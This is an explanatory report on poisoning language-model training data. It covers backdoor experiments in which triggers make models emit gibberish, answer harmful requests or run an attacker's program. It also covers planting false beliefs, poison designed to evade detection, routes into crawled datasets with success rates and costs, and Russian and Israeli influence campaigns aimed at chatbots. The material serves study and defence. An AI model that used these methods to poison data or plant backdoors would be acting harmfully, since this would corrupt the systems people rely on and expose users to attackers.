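Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour. They continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

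The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, a chatbot model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They note that an attacker could pose as one of the contractors who supply fine-tuning examples, although few researchers have studied how practical that would be.

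### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Suppose a developer's training set grows tenfold, from 260 billion to 2.6 trillion tokens. An attacker who had to control 0.00016 per cent of it would now need 2,500 documents instead of 250. If success depends on the number of documents rather than their share, 250 are still enough, even though they make up only 0.000016 per cent of the larger set.

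The difference is much greater if planted documents make up 0.1 per cent of the training data, as earlier experiments assumed. In a set of 2.6 trillion tokens, that share is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. One person could publish 250 documents, but publishing 1.5 million would be a large operation.

A bigger training set may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect the planted pages. If each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, the attacker needs only half as many. In the earlier example, getting 250 automated comments into the training data cost about $250. But the poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a typical comment, so 250 comments might not be enough.

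Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a developer can add billions of clean pages without showing the model a different response to it.

The largest training set in the experiment had 260 billion tokens. Extending the result to 2.6 trillion assumes that the pattern continues at ten times that size.

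### What the 250-document result leaves open

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a very simple behaviour, partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the German backdoor slowly weakened as they trained Pythia on more clean text. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading models. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents can change a belief, plant a complicated behaviour or corrupt a leading chatbot.

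Summaries often leave these limits out. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment as evidence that planted behaviour survives later training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess this. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) is more careful and does not assume that success rates carry over between experiments.

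Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested which effects of poisoning later training removes. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1 per cent) were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless chatbots.

Three of their attacks were backdoors. A trigger that produced gibberish survived the fine-tuning and worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts. So did a trigger that made the chatbot repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third trigger was meant to make the chatbot answer harmful requests, but after fine-tuning the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) wrongly lists this attack among those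 that survived.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. The attack still survived fine-tuning when poisoned text made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, or 1 million tokens, but had no clear effect at a tenth of that. This fits reasonably well with Souly and colleagues' finding that 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough and 168,000, the amount in 100 documents, were not.

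Hu and colleagues tested whether planted text could teach a more complicated behaviour, running an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They included the planted text in the 100 billion tokens used to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, the largest agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test tasks, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

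The trigger in those tests was an ordinary-looking file path. A rare string of characters worked much less well, with a rate of 10.5 per cent in the largest agent. Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test fewer planted documents. With 2,500 documents, the agent ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of tasks.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. A similar amount of text can reliably make a model produce gibberish but only rarely make an agent run a harmful command. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured success after all the later training and ran the low-dose test only once. Even a rate of 1.4 per cent could matter for an agent with many users, since a single success lets the attacker run a program on someone's machine.

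In Hu and colleagues' tests, poisoning the same share of the training data succeeded more often in larger models. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* describes a 2024 study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. These results give little reason to expect that size alone will protect leading models, but they don't establish how much poisoned data it would take to change one.

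### Changing a belief

Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack had no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, and planted conversations in which a chatbot always favoured one side, such as HP printers over Epson printers. After fine-tuning, the models still tended to favour the planted answers.

This is the closest test of what a promoter wants, but it used 100 million tokens of poison, and the researchers did not try smaller doses. They also measured only which of two prepared sentences the model rated as more probable, and a chatbot can rate the sentence favouring HP higher without recommending HP in an ordinary conversation. The effect may also be fragile, since fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference from the larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

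A model's beliefs are harder to change than its responses to a trigger because it also learns from text that contradicts the planted claim. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports tests in which models that had already learned a fact, such as that hockey players hit a puck, were trained further on a mixture containing false versions of it. When 10 per cent of the data was false, the models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the data was false, and to over 55 per cent when 90 per cent or more was false.

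Medical misinformation seems to need a much smaller share of the training data. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a study in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, an American hospital group.

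The two results may be compatible, because 0.001 per cent of all the training text can be a large share of the text on one subject. If one token in 10,000 concerns a particular drug, false claims about it that make up one token in 100,000 are roughly a tenth of the training text about that drug. For an obscure drug, the false claims could outnumber the true ones.

### How many documents does a false fact need?

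In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to make a model adopt a single false claim. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that presented the claim as true. The model usually began to adopt it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, needed more documents and were easier to dislodge.

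In the main tests, which used 40,000 documents per claim, the model also used many of the false claims when doing tasks. After training on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it could use the wrong temperature in a recipe or in code for a smart oven. It often defended such claims when another chatbot argued against them. Replacing well-known institutions in the documents with invented ones made no difference, so someone planting documents may not need to impersonate a respected source.

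This amount may not carry over to pretraining. The researchers trained a finished model on roughly equal numbers of false documents and ordinary web pages. An attacker's documents would be a tiny part of a pretraining set, which might also contain many true accounts.

The documents are cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 with one model, and about $16 with another. At those prices, generating 0.001 per cent of a trillion-token training set would cost between $8 and $40. An attacker would spend almost all of their money on getting the text published and collected.

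Repeating one sentence has a shallower effect than publishing varied documents. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When tested directly on these facts, the models preferred the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick a capital in a game. The false training raised the share of games that ended with the planted city by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model may therefore repeat a planted claim while its other answers change little.

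A model can also keep repeating a false story when it no longer gives the details. Tian and Rizoiu gave a model an extra round of training that included 100 passages based on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when they had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The resulting models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. They often did so even when they no longer gave the false number. The passages made up 1.76 per cent of the text in the extra round, a far larger share than one story would have in pretraining.

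Converting the doses to tokens makes the experiments easier to compare:

| Experiment | Largest model | Dose | Effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 420,000 tokens (0.00016% at that size) | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested on chatbots |
| Zhang and colleagues, backdoor | 7 billion | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | Gibberish after a trigger | Survived |
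| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 500,000 tokens (0.0005%) | Agent ran a harmful command on 1.4% of tasks | Measured after all training |
| Zhang and colleagues, beliefs | 7 billion | 100 million tokens (0.1%), covering many comparisons | Leaned towards a product or false fact | Survived |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | 1 to 5 million tokens (about half of the documents) | Began to treat a false claim as true | Planted in the last stage |

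### Poison that a search would miss

In most of these experiments, a developer who knew what to look for could find the planted behaviour in the training data. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that this is not always possible. They taught models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though the response never followed that prompt in the training data.

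The researchers first calculated how a trained model's parameters would change if it learned the secret. They then searched for different text that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction. Poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens was enough, and the models' scores on standard tests did not noticeably fall.

The researchers designed the method so that a dataset's owner could check whether somebody had trained on it. The secret was a random sequence, with responses of up to five tokens, which is enough for a fingerprint but not for an advertisement. The method also requires knowing the target model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, which an outsider may not know.

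*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can miss the effect of planted data even if they test it by training a model on that data alone. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

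More clean data therefore made the poison stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists has no basis for linking German to Michael's name rather than to the task of continuing a list. Clean lists without his name separate the two, so the model links German to the name. With 30,000 lists in total, the backdoor was strongest when 30 per cent were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

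The effect can also extend to harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant cheating on tests after being told that only passing mattered. Trained on those examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when given the same instruction. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when clean examples made up 80 per cent of the training data.

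Even with dilution, the model needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled them. These were fine-tuning experiments, so the results may not hold for pretraining. But they do show that testing each purchase separately can miss a backdoor. A buyer could train a model on one seller's data, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that data with a clean batch from someone else.

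### What each adversary needs

A seller who only wants payment doesn't need to plant a backdoor or change the model's answers on a topic, and a backdoor would just give the buyer another reason to complain.

Zhang and colleagues point out that website owners could sabotage a chatbot with a backdoor to stop it from using their work. The owners would put a gibberish trigger on their own pages, and a chatbot that had learned the trigger would break down whenever it retrieved one of them. A few hundred documents might be enough to create the backdoor, if it survived later training.

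Making a model worse at everything requires a share of the data, not a fixed number of documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The results roughly followed this formula:

*loss of quality = C × (poisoned share)ᵃ*

The values of *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the training set grows tenfold and the amount of junk stays the same, the damage falls to about a third when *a* is 0.5 and to a tenth when *a* is 1. People who feed errors to crawlers through services such as Poison Fountain would therefore have to produce more of them to do the same damage as training sets grow.

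A promoter usually needs to change what a model says about a product in any conversation, because customers don't type secret phrases. The promoter could use an ordinary phrase such as "best gear cable" as a trigger, but many other pages contain that phrase and recommend other brands. The finding that a constant number of documents is enough for a rare trigger may not apply to such a common phrase. A new product with no reviews should be easier to promote, although few customers will ask about it by name.

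Persuaders also need to change the model's beliefs, and they have the best chance on subjects with little other text. A plausible story about a recent or obscure event has less to compete with than a denial of something that thousands of pages confirm. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that several thousand varied documents would work better than one slogan repeated several thousand times, though the persuader would still have to get those documents into the training data.

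## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Planted material is most likely to end up in a training set when the attacker knows in advance which pages the set will include. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can know this for some image datasets and for Wikipedia. Someone who posts on the open web has to guess whether the page will be included.

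### Buying expired domains

Many publishers of image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. The pictures can change after the list comes out. Suppose a list includes a photograph of a bicycle from a shop's website. If the shop closes and stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Developers who download the dataset after that get the new picture with the old caption.

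In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten of these datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.71 per cent of the images were on expired domains. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, the share was 6.48 per cent. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of any of the datasets, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, 0.1 per cent of its images were on domains that could be bought for under $1,000 in total.

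The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether people still downloaded the lists. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but sent back only error messages. To measure the possible damage, they trained an image-recognition model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, for each attack. The model gave six of ten target images the wrong label the researchers had chosen, and a safety filter built on this kind of model flagged nine of ten harmless images as indecent.

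Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner answered every request with an advert.

They recommended that publishers add a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. The check is optional because it also rejects pictures that have changed for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Many websites had probably just resized or compressed the others. A developer who insisted on the check would lose more than half of the pictures still available.

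Three large datasets released after the researchers' warning had no hashes. LAION (2024) reissued its largest list, LAION-5B, but did so to remove links to suspected child abuse images. The domains in the remaining links can still expire.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers use the snapshots it publishes. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot that captures an article before they do keeps the false text permanently.

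When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, its snapshots started on fixed dates and copied articles in a fixed order. An outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when a particular article would be copied. In 18 months of edits, the researchers also found that about a third of reversions took longer than an hour. They made no edits themselves, but combined the two results to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of articles.

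The 6.5 per cent figure is best read as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot. The chance was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages tested, and reached 25.3 per cent in one of them. No attacker could realistically poison 6.5 per cent of the whole encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two fixes. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5 per cent of them from malicious edits timed to the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted volunteers' corrections before releasing it.

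The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since changed its snapshots for other reasons. According to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), it cut them from two a month to one in January 2026. This halves the number of opportunities to plant text in them. The foundation also introduced a new export system to guarantee a level of service, according to its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The new system draws on a table of current pages that the foundation updates daily. The old system still produces the file containing only articles and a few related pages, so anyone who trains on that file may still be exposed.

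### Posting comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who has no idea which pages a developer will use and has a program post comments on ordinary websites. They call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the inclusion probability by multiplying three chances:

*inclusion probability = chance that a page has comments × chance that extraction keeps the planted comment × chance that the page then passes the filters*

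Researchers searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl batch for signs of a comment system and found one on 3.4 per cent. In stored copies of pages with comments, they also replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. A standard program for extracting a page's text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

For the third, they used the filters behind Dolma 3, the open dataset on which the OLMo 3 models trained. These consist of simple rules, a detector that keeps only English pages and a quality classifier. If the attacker tries a million pages, the numbers fall as follows:

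| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

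Most of those attempts would fail, because only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment system. A posted comment has about a one in 25 chance of reaching the training set. The earlier example of about $1 per included comment treated every attempt as a posted comment. The real cost could be much lower if attempts on pages without a comment system cost almost nothing.

Planted text rarely changes whether a page passes the filters, because they score each page as a whole and the planted text is only a few dozen words long. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments. Most of the rejected pages would have failed anyway, for instance because they were in another language.

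Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's pages is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. But to affect that many pages, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment system, or about 73 million pages in a batch of 2.16 billion.

### What the estimate leaves out

Some pages display comments but don't let strangers post them. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429, or 23 per cent, allowed posts without an account. If the attacker can use only those, 250 documents require about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000. An attacker could also register accounts, but that would take more work.

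Spam filters and moderators would remove many of the comments that did get posted. The researchers' estimate doesn't account for these losses because, to avoid vandalising real websites, they posted only on test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings. If websites removed nine in ten planted comments before a crawler arrived, the attacker would need ten times as many pages.

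Comments are also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiment. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. To plant the same 420,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set, which would mean trying to post on more than 6 million pages. The attacker may need fewer, because part of each document in the experiment was ordinary text.

### Planted pages that crawlers really collected

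The HALFLIFE estimate comes from a simulation. Zhang and colleagues, who studied anti-AI communities on Reddit, looked for planted text in real datasets. They traced the output of Poison Fountain, which serves text and code with deliberate errors, and of two "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They found 564 different documents from these three sources in Common Crawl's batches from January to June 2026.

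All three sources were sites run by the tools' own developers. The researchers checked five other sites that Reddit users said were serving such text, and Common Crawl had stored no planted text from any of them. One blocked AI crawlers, and another, an independent installation of Poison Fountain, did not appear in the archive.

Zhang and colleagues then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. Two of the batches behind it contained 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Its text is nonsense about a baseball team that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0 per cent passed. At that rate, about one of the 36 pages would be expected to survive. A single page is very little evidence, but it suggests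 that this kind of simulation can be roughly right.

Survival varies enormously between sets of filters. Zhang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's text, along with a random sample of unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, on reconstructions of three public pipelines:

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text that passes | Ordinary unfiltered pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
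| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the C4 and FineWeb filters more often than ordinary pages did, partly because only 28 per cent of the ordinary pages were in English. The filters that removed Poison Fountain's text did so because its format resembles technical documentation, not because of its errors.

Graf and colleagues used only Dolma 3's filters. If we replace their 5.5 per cent with this table's rates for ordinary pages, an attacker must try between about 67,000 pages (with C4) and 5 million (with DCLM) to get 250 documents. This is a rough guide, because pages with comments differ from the average page. Commercial laboratories don't publish their filters, so their rates could fall inside or outside the table's range.

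Filters for code appear to block even less. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code files by hand and found a defect, such as broken logic, in 66.5 per cent of them. Yet 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code passed the public filters of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2's training data came from public code archives, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would reach a similar model only if someone uploaded it to such an archive.

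### Why adverts don't work

Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed adverts almost never leave any text for a model to learn from, although anyone can pay to have their adverts appear on thousands of reputable websites. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. 92.9 per cent of the slots held only an empty placeholder, because the advert loads when a visitor's browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it.

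Some other crawlers run this code, so the researchers visited 10,000 of the pages again with an automated browser. Most of the slots now had adverts, but 75.9 per cent of the slots showed the advert in a separate frame, whose text does not become part of the page. Another 5.6 per cent added text to the page, but none of it came from advertisers. Two thirds was Google's own suggested topics, and the rest was stray code.

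These adverts therefore have almost no chance of being included. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or adverts that a website's owner adds by hand, which can be ordinary text, but an attacker would have to arrange those with each website separately.

### What happens when a model rewrites the page

Some developers try to improve quality by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which also affects planted text. Graf and colleagues took several hundred poisoned pages that had passed the filters and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

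| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger in front of an answer to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes most backdoors because a model paraphrasing a paragraph usually drops the meaningless string that serves as the trigger. The harmful answers survived in 70 per cent of cases, but without the trigger, a model trained on them doesn't learn to respond to a secret signal. A false claim in ordinary prose looks like part of the page's meaning, so a good paraphrase should preserve it.

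If a developer rewrote every page and threw away the originals, an attacker would have to try about 2.8 million pages to get 250 documents with an intact trigger, but only about 285,000 to get 250 with an intact claim. A developer might well keep the originals, though. The successful mixture in Kang and colleagues' experiments was two thirds ordinary web text, and rewriting doesn't remove triggers from that part. Rewriting is therefore a useful defence against backdoors but a poor one against promotion and persuasion.

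### Do planted comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments to see whether they had an effect. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company for various reasons, such as safety or comfort. They put 40 of the exchanges in the training data and kept 20 for testing. The test measured how often a model rated the sentence favouring the first company as more probable than the same sentence with the names swapped.

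The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Planted text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens in pretraining. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean examples to make it a chatbot. These are the results for the largest model, with exchanges laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant:

| Share of planted tokens | Change after pretraining | Change after fine-tuning |
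|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

At the highest dose, the pretrained model preferred the planted answer 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning removed most of this difference. The remaining 2.6 points amount to fewer than two of the 60 test questions, so they could easily be chance.

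Smaller models kept more of the planted preference after fine-tuning, with the smallest retaining about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. If this trend continued, leading models would keep very little of it, but they are far larger than any model tested. The researchers also tried exchanges without the "user" and "assistant" labels, which look more like real comments. Before fine-tuning, these changed the largest model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the labelled exchanges did, but the effect was gone afterwards.

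This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which models of up to 7 billion parameters still leaned towards HP printers over Epson after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues planted only 40 different texts, all short exchanges. Their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the highest dose of planted text was 52 million tokens. At that dose, each exchange must have appeared roughly 26,000 times. Other researchers have found that a model can learn to repeat a sentence it has seen many times while its other answers change little.

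The highest dose is far more than anyone could plausibly plant through comments. It is 52 million tokens, or about a million comments of 50 tokens each. Getting that many through Dolma 3's filters would require trying to plant comments on over 770 million pages, more than a third of a Common Crawl batch. The lowest dose would require about 10,000 comments to get through, which would mean trying about 8 million pages. A well-funded campaign could do that, but this dose produced a change of only 2.3 points in the largest model after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues did not test whether more varied comments would have a more lasting effect.

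## Have influence operations got their text into AI models?

Graf and colleagues posted their comments only on test sites, but governments and their contractors publish huge amounts of political text on the real web. Some of them may be writing for AI models as well as for people. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb or cite a chosen narrative.

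A campaign can change a model through its training data only if a crawler stores the text (presence), the model learns it (absorption) and the model's answers then change (effect). The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others, and reports about grooming often treat evidence of one step as proof of another.

### Does the Pravda network write for machines?

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, much of it in translation, and do no reporting of their own.

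The sites have few human readers, which is one reason researchers suspect that the network is meant for another audience. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, concludes that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape what language models say. It notes that the English-language site has a sitemap, a directory of pages that lets a crawler find every article quickly.

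John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now works as a propagandist in Moscow, has claimed that his websites "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). It's unclear what this figure measures, but it may be a garbled version of the share of wrong answers in some test of chatbots.

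These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. Sitemaps also help search engines, and millions of ordinary sites have them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same subject. A campaign designed for chatbots would do better to concentrate on subjects that nobody else covers. The network is so cheap to run that it might survive just because someone in Moscow judges it by the number of articles it publishes.

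### A contract for "GPT framing"

Israel has left much clearer evidence of intent. In September 2025, its foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X, a firm led by Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The contract is public because American law requires firms doing this kind of work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department. It was initially worth $6 million, according to The Intercept (2026).

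Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that the contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT models power ChatGPT, so this presumably means getting chatbots to present subjects the way Israel wants. Much of the work is ordinary campaigning, with at least 80 per cent of the content tailored to young people on platforms such as TikTok and a target of 50 million views a month.

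The contract also requires monthly search engine optimisation campaigns, according to Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he uses front websites. Within days of the United States and Israel starting to bomb Iran in late February 2026, these sites began publishing a stream of articles supporting the attacks. Sludge (2026) found that some articles said Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes and others linked anti-war protesters to the Chinese Communist Party.

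The filings show what Israel bought and what Clock Tower X published, but not whether any chatbot's answers changed. If the sites do affect answers, it is probably through retrieval. Search engine optimisation affects what chatbots retrieve, and training would be too slow for articles about a war that is only days old.

### How can one audit find 33 per cent and another 5?

The alarm about Pravda began with an audit by NewsGuard, the company that also counts AI content farms. In March 2025, it reported that ten chatbots, tested on 15 false claims spread by the network, repeated them in 33 per cent of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's summary attributes this to Pravda's text entering the chatbots' training data. But some chatbots search the web, so the audit can't show whether a false claim came from training or from a page the chatbot had just found.

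Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller test a month later and got a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. To allow for chance, they used four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

The citations depended heavily on the kind of question:

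| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on well-known claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on details found only in Pravda's stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. A chatbot that searches for NATO troops in Ukraine finds many good reports, but one that searches for 13 laboratories in Armenia may find little except Pravda.

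The choice of questions therefore explains part of the gap between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues describe NewsGuard's questions as obscure and designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. But the subjects of the questions can't explain the whole gap, because five of the 13 questions in the second test covered claims NewsGuard had tested. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five questions, the rate for them would be 13 per cent, far below NewsGuard's 33 per cent.

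The wording of the questions probably matters as well. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and told the chatbots to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources, which may have made them more likely to check the claims. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers against the chatbots even when they mentioned a false claim only to warn about it. NewsGuard's report did not include its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributed. When Alena Radina, who wrote the UTS article, tried two of NewsGuard's claims on ChatGPT and Copilot, both chatbots called them false.

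### Gaps and grooming can both be real

Alyukov and colleagues take their results as evidence against grooming, arguing that if it had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda in response to all kinds of questions. Citations are good evidence about retrieval, because they show which pages a chatbot found in a search. They are poor evidence about training, because a model could repeat a false claim it had learned in training without citing anything.

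In the study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, or 13.5 per cent of its own answers, yet it never cited Pravda. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, but mostly in answers that didn't support the false claim. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or made its answers up. The researchers doubt that the false answers were made up, because several chatbots failed on the same questions, but they can't rule it out.

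An operation can also exploit a data void deliberately. The experiments with hot dogs and invented products showed how easily a page can influence chatbots when it has no competition, and a propagandist who invents an event starts with the only page about it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) makes a similar argument about propaganda exploiting gaps in online information. Sadeghi co-wrote NewsGuard's report, so the two sides agree about the gaps and disagree mainly about how often Russia benefits from them.

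### The audits of 2026

Newer audits cover more recent chatbots and different questions, and their results vary even more:

| Audit | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | Ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, three of them on well-known claims | Four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
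| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | Five models | 16.6% served the organisation's aim |
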